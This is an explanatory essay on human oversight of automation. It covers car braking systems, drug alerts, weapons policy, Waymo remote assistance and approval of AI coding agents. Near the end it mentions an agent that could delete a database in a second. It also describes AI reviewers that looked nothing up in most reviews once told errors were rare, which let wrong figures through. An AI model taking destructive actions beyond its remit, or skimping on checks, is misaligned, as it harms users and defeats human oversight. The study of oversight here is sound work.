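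Ford's reasons for the restriction are sensible, but what the company told drivers is harder to defend. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a crash avoidance system, but it does not mention that the car won't slow for stationary vehicles when traveling above 65 mph. A driver who has often watched her car slow behind other traffic would have little reason to suspect this limit.

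### Braking for no reason

Some Tesla drivers reported that their cars braked with nothing ahead, which they called phantom braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed a four-year investigation of 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. Drivers typically reported that the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds while on cruise control at highway speed. Many of these incidents happened in sunshine, with shadows on the road. Some of Tesla's data were consistent with a link to the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

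Tesla changed the software in early 2022, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA identified no collisions, and drivers had usually cancelled the braking by pressing the accelerator. The agency closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard", though it did not rule out a defect. Its summary has no figures on missed hazards, so the fall in reported incidents could reflect better recognition, a higher threshold for braking, or both.

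Those complaints concerned cruise control. False alarms from AEB may be more dangerous because it can brake much harder. In October 2025 NHTSA upgraded an investigation of about 250,000 heavy trucks made by Daimler Truck's North American company. The agency had 347 reports of possible needless emergency braking, including 24 with a crash and 13 with an alleged injury (NHTSA, *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors*, 2025). The company replied that the vast majority of false activations were very brief and slowed the truck by 5 mph.

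The trucks came with automatic emergency braking (AEB) from two product lines, and one line had a much lower rate of complaints than the other on the same models. The rate of needless braking evidently depends on the AEB system. But the complaints covered only false alarms, and the system with fewer complaints might also have missed more hazards.

### Why systems wait, and what waiting costs

A system can also reduce false alarms by acting later. As the car approaches an object, the object grows larger in the camera image and it becomes clearer whether it is in the car's path. Many apparent hazards also disappear, because the car ahead turns off or the driver was about to change lanes anyway. According to *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (2023), the system has to intervene early enough to prevent the crash, but a driver who could still have avoided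 it comfortably may find the intervention a nuisance.

How long a system can wait before acting depends on the car's speed. A driver who swerves with a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second every second moves two metres across in about 0.9 seconds at any speed. The time she needs for braking grows with speed, but at 50 km/h it is also about 0.9 seconds if the car slows by 8 metres per second every second, as in the earlier examples. In town, the system can therefore wait until the driver has almost no other way to avoid a collision.

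At 108 km/h, a car has to start braking 1.9 seconds before impact to stop in time. The driver could still steer around the obstacle for another second, so a car that brakes this early will sometimes brake for a driver who was about to steer. If the car waits and the driver doesn't steer, it hits the obstacle. The impact speed is √(*v*² − 2*avt*), where *v* is the initial speed, *a* the deceleration and *t* the time to collision when braking starts. The car hits the obstacle at 54 km/h if it starts braking at 1.4 seconds, and at 78 km/h if it starts at 0.9 seconds.

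The US standard for AEB bans any contact in the track tests, but NHTSA lets manufacturers decide when braking begins. The carmakers' association pointed out in its petition against the rule that the time to collision at which braking began had varied by at least 0.15 seconds in tests of three cars at 16 to 40 km/h. A car that starts braking 0.15 seconds too late at 40 km/h hits the target at about 19 km/h.

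To pass every run, a manufacturer has to make its cars brake slightly earlier than physically necessary, which increases the risk of false alarms. NHTSA was not persuaded, and replied that manufacturers are responsible for controlling variation between cars of the same model. According to Nelson Mullins, the association's president said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". The rule could frustrate them by causing needless braking, although the standard's two false-activation tests should limit this.

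### Compliance and reliance

A false alarm causes a needless chime or stop, and it also changes how people respond to later alarms. Joachim Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means skipping precautions while it is silent. His example is a cockpit warning of ice in the carburettor, which can make an engine fail. A pilot who deals with the ice when the warning comes on is complying, and one who doesn't check for ice because the warning is off is relying on it.

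Ideally, a person's compliance would depend on the share of alarms that are true, and her reliance on the share of silences that are safe. These shares can differ greatly. In the invented example above, only 9% of alarms are true, but all except about one in a million silences are safe. One might therefore expect false alarms to damage compliance and misses to damage reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who did two tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge's value left a permitted range. Each student completed 80 trials, and the gauge went out of range in 40 of them.

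A quarter of the students had no help with the gauge, and a quarter had an alarm that was always right. For another quarter, the alarm caught all 40 failures but also went off in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. For the last quarter, it never went off falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect alarms were right in 60% of trials, and the students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

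False alarms made students much slower to comply with true ones. Students with the perfect alarm responded in 0.41 seconds on average, and those whose alarm often missed failures were about as fast, at 0.37 seconds. Students who had experienced many false alarms took 1.69 seconds, apparently because they checked the gauge first. Students with no alarm responded to failures in only 0.91 seconds. At 108 km/h, a driver who took an extra 1.28 seconds to respond to a collision warning would travel another 38 metres.

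The researchers measured reliance by how well students controlled the ball before any alarm or failure, since students who trusted a silent alarm could ignore the gauge and concentrate on the ball. As expected, misses made their control worse. False alarms worsened it at least as much, even though students have no reason to check the gauge during silence if the alarm never misses a failure. Misses reduced reliance but left compliance intact, while false alarms reduced both.

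One explanation the researchers offer is that people notice a false alarm immediately but may not notice a miss until later, if at all, so false alarms do more to convince them that the whole system is unreliable. The experiment was small, with eight students in each group, and the alarms were wrong far more often than most designers would accept. Still, 56% of the alarms in the false-alarm group were true, compared with 9% in the invented example.

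### When clinicians override drug alerts

People who get false alarms all day can end up overriding most warnings, as happens with prescribing software in hospitals. The software warns a clinician if, for example, a drug she has ordered could interact with another drug or trigger a recorded allergy, and she can accept the warning or override it. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviews 44 studies of interaction alerts and estimates that clinicians override 79.8% of them.

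The rate can be even higher for allergy alerts. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 allergy alerts at a large hospital in Alabama in 2023, about 11 for each patient who had any. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them.

An override is correct if the alert is false, or if the clinician has good reason to think the drug's benefit outweighs the risk. Many of the Alabama overrides were probably correct. Fewer than 10% of the alerts concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest were for related drugs. In 70% of cases the hospital had already given the patient the drug that set off the alert. The researchers suggest that the software could suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts for this reason. The lower figure seems safer, because it counts only patients who received the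 drug after the hospital had recorded the allergy. An earlier dose might have caused the recorded reaction.

But the clinicians also overrode 98.5% of the alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, only slightly less than the rate for other alerts. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers that they often anticipate false alerts and dismiss them by picking a meaningless reason, such as the default option. Someone who does this will be right most of the time, but will also dismiss the rare alert that matters. Masud and colleagues cite earlier research linking inappropriate overrides to a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from a drug.

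The override rate alone doesn't show whether physicians are using good judgement or acting out of habit. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewers checked 382 alerts against patients' records and found only 7.3% clinically relevant, though they had chosen drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode. Overriding alerts like these is usually right. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* looked at warnings about drugs and poor kidney function. Prescribers overrode 78.2% of them, close to the average for interaction alerts, but reviewers examined 289 of the overrides and judged only 29.4% appropriate. Across the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to more than 90%.

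The benefit to patients is also uncertain. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only eight suitable studies, with 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed what clinicians prescribed, but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. The estimated reduction in the odds of these interactions was 14%, with a confidence interval from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase, so a worthwhile benefit remains possible.

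## In the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

A drug alert leaves the decision with the clinician, while an emergency brake acts whether or not the driver has decided anything. People often describe such differences by saying that someone is in, on or out of the loop, but they use these phrases loosely. Asking what happens if the person does nothing makes the phrases more exact.

A person is in the loop if the machine won't act unless she does, as when a car suggests a lane change and waits for the driver to confirm it. She is on the loop if the machine acts without her but she could have stopped or corrected it, like a driver who watches her car steer itself along a motorway. She is out of the loop if the machine acts without her and she could not have affected the result in time. The F-16 pilot who fainted over Arizona was out of the loop when his aircraft pulled itself out of its dive,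 although he had the right to override it at any moment.

As that case suggests, the question alone only separates "in the loop" from the other two positions. To tell "on" from "out", one also has to ask whether her acting would have made a difference, which depends on her as well as on the machine's design.

It also depends on the action. The same driver can be in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for steering and out of the loop for the airbag, which inflates faster than she can blink. The machine's failures to act count too. In the San Antonio crash, the Mach-E failed to brake for a stationary car, and its driver, who was supposed to be on the loop, did not intervene.

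### Four conditions

A person can affect what a machine does only if she has the information to judge its action, the time to do so, the competence to judge well and the authority to refuse or intervene.

Suppose a hospital's software proposes changes to patients' drip rates, and a technician has to confirm each change before the pump makes it. Her screen shows the new rate but none of the patient's readings. The prompt disappears after five seconds, and she has no training in the drugs. If she refuses, the same prompt comes back a minute later and her manager asks why there was a delay. Nothing happens unless she presses the button, so by the simple test she is in the loop. But she meets none of the four conditions, and she will press the button whatever the software proposes. Her confirmation delays each change by a few seconds, but the patients get the same doses as they would if the software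 ran the pumps alone.

An approver improves the machine's choices only if she is more likely to refuse a harmful proposal than a useful one. If she refused one in ten at random, she would stop a tenth of the harmful changes and a tenth of the useful ones, and the share of harmful changes among those that went through would stay the same.

Even a well-qualified approver with full authority can fail if her information is wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon through a long firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

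No machine chose that target, but someone who approves a machine's proposals is in a similar position if all she knows about them comes from the machine. Ramos thinks AI might have helped him by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but he opposes letting it make the decision.

### Ten levels of automation

"In the loop" comes from control engineering, where it meant that a person was part of the control loop. The best-known attempt to grade the positions between full human control and none is in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review for the US Navy of work on underwater robots.

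Controlling an underwater robot directly from the surface can be slow and clumsy. If the robot has no cable, it must communicate by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres per second in water. At three kilometres, an operator who moves the robot's arm waits four seconds to find out what happened. One solution is supervisory control, in which the operator gives the computer a short task, watches it work and steps in when necessary.

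A manipulator built at MIT in the same period could take a nut off a bolt. The operator placed the gripper on the nut and started a program, which gave the nut half a turn and then pulled. If the resistance was above a set force, the nut was still on the thread, and the program turned it again. The operator could take over at any time by pulling on the control stick. He was in the loop when he started the job and on the loop while it ran.

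Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels, paraphrased here with the answer to the test added.

| Level | Division of work | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to handing it to the computer to carry out | Nothing happens |
| 2 | The computer helps by listing options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | The computer lists options and suggests one | Nothing happens |
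| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | Nothing happens |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | The computer acts |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did | The computer acts |
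| 8 | As level 7, but it tells her only if she asks | The computer acts |
| 9 | As level 7, but it decides whether to tell her | The computer acts |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell her | The computer acts if it decides to |

The person is in the loop at levels 1 to 5 and on the loop at level 6. At both levels 5 and 6, the computer chooses what to do and the person can reject its choice. But if the person has left the room, the work stops at level 5 and goes ahead at level 6.

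From level 7 up, she is out of the loop for that action unless she can still undo it. A report afterwards may let her correct the next action.

The scale measures different things at different levels. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how much advice the computer gives, while levels 7 to 9 differ only in how much it tells the person afterwards. The scale also has no natural place for a computer that gathers all the information and leaves every decision to a person.

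### Four stages instead of one scale

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) dealt with this in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* by splitting the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. The stages resemble those of the control loop, except that checking the result is not a separate stage, because it means gathering and analysing information again.

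The table rates four systems in this way. The ratings are rough, but they bring out differences that a single number would conceal.

| System | Gathering information | Analysing it | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night-vision display | High | None | None | None |
| Forward collision warning | High | High | Low | None |
| Penda Health's clinical tool | Low | High | Medium | None |
| Automatic emergency braking | High | High | High | High |

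The collision warning and the clinical tool both leave the action to a person. The car measures the gap to the vehicle ahead by itself, but the clinical tool can check only what the clinician has typed into the record. If she leaves out a symptom, the tool may show green for a patient who is seriously ill.

Parasuraman and his co-authors meant the model to help designers decide what to automate. Designers would first consider how each choice affects the performance of the people involved, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be.

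### Military use of the terms

In discussions of weapons, "the loop" usually means selecting a target and attacking it. When a person is in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets she has selected. When she is on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, but she watches and can stop it. When she is out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets and no one can intervene. The US Air Force used the distinction in a 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, in which it expected people to move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop".

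Weapons designers use "out of the loop" to describe how a system is meant to work, whereas psychologists use it to describe a person who has lost track of what the system is doing. A drone operator whose system is designed to keep her on the loop can still end up out of the loop, for example if the enemy jams her radio link.

The main US policy is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in it, although people often assume that it requires one.

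The directive defines three kinds of weapon:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.
- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon that an operator can stop before it does unacceptable damage.

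These correspond roughly to having a person in, out of and on the loop. The match isn't exact, because a homing missile counts as semi-autonomous even if nobody can call it back. The operator is in the loop when she selects the target but out of it after launch.

The directive also partly covers the four conditions. Operators need clear feedback on the system's status, training in its limits, and procedures for switching its functions on and off. The directive addresses time mostly in its definition of a supervised weapon, which the operator must be able to stop before the damage becomes unacceptable. Every system must also complete its attacks within a period and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask the operator for more input.

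An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces field it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided that the weapons target objects and not people. A supervisor has the least time to intervene during such attacks, but waiting for her approval could be fatal. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

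Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the 2023 version of the directive, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

These rules may be changing. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and required it to review the directive every year after that. The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or weakened operators' ability to exercise judgement.

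Congress has been considering writing the human-judgement requirement into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the requirement's wording "has lacked a clear definition". The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, completed in June, would require systems to allow supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, and give controllers adequate monitoring data. It would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

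NOTUS's news report *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill doesn't describe what the human judgement would look like. The criticism seems fair, because the draft lists what the machine must make possible, and an operator could have all of that and still approve every target without looking.

### Hard cases

A driver using partial automation (Level 2) is on the loop by design. The car keeps steering if she does nothing, and she can correct it by turning the wheel or braking. When she looks down at her phone, she loses the information she needs and is out of the loop until she looks up and understands the situation. Even a driver who watches the road lacks information if the manual leaves out a limit like the Mach-E's 65 mph restriction.

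A driver reading a book at Level 3 is out of the loop too, but she is allowed to be until the car signals her to take over. Being out of the loop isn't always a fault, but it becomes dangerous when safety depends on a person who is absent or can't resume control in time.

A driver who can cancel automatic emergency braking is on the loop in principle. But at motorway speed the braking may start only about two seconds before impact, and she may need most of that time to work out why the car is braking. If the braking is a mistake and lasts longer, she has a better chance of cancelling it, as Tesla drivers had with phantom braking.

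The test also applies to the machine. In ordinary driving, the automatic emergency brake is on the driver's loop, because her actions take effect unless it intervenes.

An operator who approves targets in seconds is in the loop, since the weapon will not fire without her approval. But if software proposes 90 targets an hour and a proper check takes ten minutes, she can either give each target 40 seconds or check six properly and guess about the other 84. Either way, most targets don't get a proper check, so her approval does little to catch mistakes. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics raised this concern at a hearing in Washington in September. The weapon could still count as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09, because the operator formally selects the targets.

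A driverless taxi might stop at a partly closed road and send a remote assistant a request to use the opposite lane. She can answer the request but can't steer. If she doesn't reply, the taxi waits, so she is in the loop for that decision. If a child then runs into the road, she is out of the loop, because the taxi has to brake by itself. A company that advertises "human oversight" of its taxis might mean only that a person handles decisions like the one about the lane.

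The engineer who sets a machine's limits in advance is the hardest person to classify. When a hospital pump blocks an overdose because of a limit she chose, she may be asleep, and so out of the loop for that action. Her judgement affects every dose, but she can't allow for anything unusual about a particular patient. She is in a slower loop, though, because she studies reports of what went wrong and changes the limit. The directive also relies partly on limits set in advance, since commanders restrict the time and place of an operation before a weapon starts selecting targets.

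### What a single scale hides

Critics of levels of automation object that a single scale hides who does what, for example by treating "the human" as one person. According to CSIS, a typical Ukrainian or Russian drone strike takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensor feeds and a commander who decides whether to attack. If software replaced the pilot, the strike would be more automated, but the commander's role could stay the same.

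Automation can also increase a person's control, though a scale suggests that the person loses control whenever a machine gains it. Anti-lock brakes adjust the brake pressure many times a second, far faster than a driver could. This keeps the wheels turning, so the driver can still steer during an emergency stop.

The levels are also a poor fit for work that a person and a machine do at the same time. Sheridan and Verplank themselves distinguished sharing control, where both work on a task together, from trading it, where they take turns. A lane-keeping system shares control when it pushes gently on the steering wheel while the driver holds it. Their combined forces steer the car, so asking what happens if she does nothing covers only part of what she contributes.

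Researchers have also used the levels as a scientific theory to predict how automation affects people's performance. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with David Kaber that these predictions may not match what people do in complex real systems. They want research to move from artificial laboratory tasks to the problems designers face in practice. Splitting one scale into four doesn't remove the possible mismatch, because the four-stage model also rests on a simplified picture of how people process information.

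The best defence of levels is that law and everyday communication need categories. A driver has to know whether she may read a book, and she can tell from "Level 3" but not from a chart of four stages. Officials need a rule for which weapons go to senior review. Categories for these purposes can be crude, as long as people can agree on what falls into them.

Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon directive's categories need updating but not replacing. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons, as well as the drone or missile that carries out the attack. Otherwise, the review might examine a drone that only executes instructions and miss the software that issues them.

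## What a human supervisor adds, and what one costs

Rules that put a person in or on the loop rest on the idea that she makes the machine's work safer. The usual argument is redundancy: if the machine makes a mistake, a second check may catch it. The argument has four premises:

- The machine sometimes errs.
- The person errs in different cases.
- She notices the machine's errors in time to act.
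- Her corrections do more good than her mistaken interventions do harm.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. If one of the others is false, the person may add only delay, or make the results worse.

### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose a machine fails once in 1,000 cases and a person checks every case. If she catches 90% of the failures, 1 in 10,000 cases still goes wrong. If she catches 30%, 7 in 10,000 do.

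A human supervisor often catches fewer of a machine's errors than her own error rate suggests, because cases that are hard for a machine tend to be hard for a person too. A dark car without lights on a motorway at night, for example, is difficult for both a camera and a driver to see. Suppose the machine is wrong in 1 case in 1,000, and the supervisor is wrong in 5% of cases when she does the job alone. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 1 case in 20,000. If she instead misjudges 60% of the cases that the machine gets wrong, both are wrong in 12 cases in 20,000.

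Her catch rate also depends on how hard she looks, and people look less carefully for what they seldom find. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how expectations affect reviewers of AI-written client briefs, although the reviewers appear to have been AI models, not people. When they knew that 30% of the drafts contained errors, they looked something up in all 40 reviews. When the experimenters told them that the error rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and the share of briefs that reached the client with a wrong figure was 22.5%, up from zero.

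Across the experiment, reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it. All 16 errors that got through were in reviews where they had not looked up such a line.

### When a check is worth having

A person who can stop a machine's mistakes can also stop its correct actions. Suppose the machine gets 10 out of 10,000 cases wrong. A human checker catches 9 of these, but she also vetoes 0.5% of the correct actions, or about 50. If a failure does 100 units of harm and a wrong veto does 10, she prevents 900 units and causes 500. She is worth having if the net reduction of 400 units is worth more than the cost of her time. If she catches only 3 of the failures, she prevents 300 units but still causes 500, so there would be less harm without her.

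In general, a check pays if

*hpM* > *f*(1 − *p*)*F* + *C*

where *p* is the machine's failure rate, *h* the share of failures she catches, *f* the share of correct actions she wrongly stops, *M* the harm of a failure, *F* the harm of a wrong veto and *C* the cost of checking one case.

A check can therefore stop being worthwhile simply because the machine improves. With the better checker's numbers, the break-even point is about one failure in 1,800 cases, even if her time is free. If the machine fails only once in 10,000 cases, she is as good at her job as before but has far fewer failures to catch, so she prevents 90 units of harm and still causes about 500.

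The time it takes to fix a missed error matters just as much. In *Counting the Bandages*, the reviewers who expected few errors spent 21 fewer minutes checking each draft. But they let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, and each one took 600 minutes to fix, which averages 135 minutes per brief. Checking less would have saved time overall only if fixing a wrong figure had taken less than about 95 minutes.

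Before dropping a check, an organisation needs to know how often the machine fails. *Counting the Bandages* recommends about 3/*q* audits without an error, where *q* is the failure rate below which skipping the check is acceptable. For a rate of 1%, that is about 300 audits. A machine that failed in 1% of cases would get through 300 audits without an error only about 5% of the time, so a clean record is good evidence that the machine fails less often than that. The audits have to cover the same kind of task and be thorough enough to find any errors.

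### Approval and supervision compared

An approver is in the loop and a supervisor is on it. The two jobs have different costs.

| | Approval | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The machine waits for every decision | The machine keeps working |
| Workload | Grows with the number of actions | Long watching, with sudden bursts of work |
| Errors caught | Those she recognises in the proposal | Those she notices while she can still stop or undo them |
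| Scale | Limited by the time each decision takes | Limited by how many machines need her at once |
| If she is overloaded | Work stops, or she approves without looking | Errors go through |

Suppose a software agent takes 200 actions an hour and each proposal takes 15 seconds to check. Approving them all takes a person 50 minutes of every hour, which leaves little reason to use the agent. A supervisor who doesn't approve each action could do other work, but she will find out too late if the agent deletes a database in one second. Approval therefore suits rare actions that are hard to reverse, and supervision suits frequent ones that develop slowly or are easy to undo.

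### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is a US ground-based missile system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, even though people were in a position to prevent both shootings.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They believed a missile was coming for them and fired in self-defence.

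The crew were in the loop, but they had little information from outside the machine. Much of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, which made it harder to check with other units. The inquiry also found that crews had trained to recognise generic threats but not false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

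On 2 April another battery's system mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the battery to ready its launchers, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018). The system was in automatic mode, in which it fires unless somebody stops it, so that order had the same effect as an order to fire.

Firing by default makes sense during a heavy missile attack. But Iraq made only nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, according to a 2005 report on the Patriot by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. With about 60 Patriot batteries in the region, there were potentially millions of chances for one to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate was likely to produce a tragedy.

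In the formula, the harm from firing by mistake mattered unusually much because almost everything the radars detected was friendly. Waiting for a second source to confirm the threat might have saved both aircraft, but it would also have given a real missile more time to arrive. Neither crew could know in advance whether firing or waiting would be the mistake.

### How many machines one person can oversee

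Supervision is cheaper if each person can oversee several machines. In the early 2000s Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and other roboticists at Brigham Young University developed a simple formula for the maximum number, which they called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to deal with it. If a driverless taxi runs for 30 minutes between requests and each request takes 30 seconds, an operator can help 60 other taxis before the first one needs help again, so she can look after 61 in total.

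An operator with 61 taxis would be busy every second, and the requests would have to arrive at perfectly even intervals. Real requests sometimes come close together, and then taxis have to wait. Mary Cummings and her colleagues, who studied the control of several drones at once, added these waits to the interaction time, along with the time the operator takes to notice that a machine needs attention. If a taxi waits one minute on average, fan-out in the example falls from 61 to 21.

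Even the improved formula uses averages, so it does not help much when the machines all need attention for the same reason. Suppose a supervisor looks after 40 taxis, well below the theoretical limit of 61. On a normal day she is busy two-thirds of the time. Then a power cut turns off the traffic lights, and all 40 taxis send a request in the same minute. The last one waits 20 minutes, and by then the first may be stopped at another junction without working lights.

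### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of February, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, but some cars are always parked or charging. Rides are a better measure of the work. The fleet provided 400,000 a week, or about 34 for each hour an agent was on duty.

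The fleet has since grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 cars (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). With the same number of agents, there would now be around 60 cars per agent. That may not be too many, because Waymo says its cars make fewer requests per mile as the software improves.

These agents answer requests from the cars rather than watching them. When the software is unsure, it sends a request to whichever qualified agent is free. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that the average response time is "a matter of seconds" and that the car usually resolves the question before an agent answers. The car does all the driving and can reject the advice. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the senator that if nobody answers, its truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway.

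When remote staff help a self-driving car only on request, the software must detect that it needs help, because nobody is watching for mistakes it misses. Outsiders also can't calculate the fan-out, the number of cars one person can supervise, because companies don't release the data. Senator Edward J. Markey's office reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. One of them, Tesla, lets remote staff drive its cars directly at up to 10 mph.

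On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car sent a request to a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

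According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the California regulator, the first traffic signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the cars began sending far more requests than usual, and response times grew. Some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

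Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, not just at dark signals. Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this seems to be the number of stops, since there were only 829 cars.

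People had to retrieve Waymo cars at least 63 times. According to SFCTA, the cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. San Francisco's emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes (KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*).

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right for any one car, which waited as its designers intended. But the designers also decided when a car should ask for confirmation, and that rule generated hundreds of requests from a single cause. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, adds that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Answering requests one at a time may not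 help if the car at the front has to move before the others can.

Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark areas without power so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes are probably more useful than hiring extra agents, who would have little to do on an ordinary day. At a city hearing in March, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars on the road.

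An approver can also introduce an error. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, that stopped one January morning for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus illegally. Nobody was hurt.

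Five other vehicles passed the same bus while it was stopped, so the mistake was common, and perhaps easy to make. But the car had stopped correctly before the agent replied. Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, but that was little protection here because the agent was asked about the very thing the software was unsure of. Waymo cars have also passed other school buses in Austin, and the company recalled the software in December 2025. Agents might well prevent more of these incidents than they cause, but nobody outside the company can tell without knowing how many requests they receive and how many they answer wrongly.

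### Approving the actions of AI agents

AI coding agents write and run software on a user's computer, so they can delete files or break a working program. By default, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, asks the user to approve each action. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, users approve 93% of these requests.

Like the override rates for drug alerts, this approval rate is hard to interpret on its own. If 1% of proposed actions are harmful, a user who approves 93% could be stopping all of the harmful ones or hardly any.

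Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how oversight changes with experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops, typically about 45 seconds.)

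Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, because someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt. But an interruption isn't necessarily a caught error. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Comparing the two ways of working would also require a count of the mistakes users missed, which the study doesn't have.

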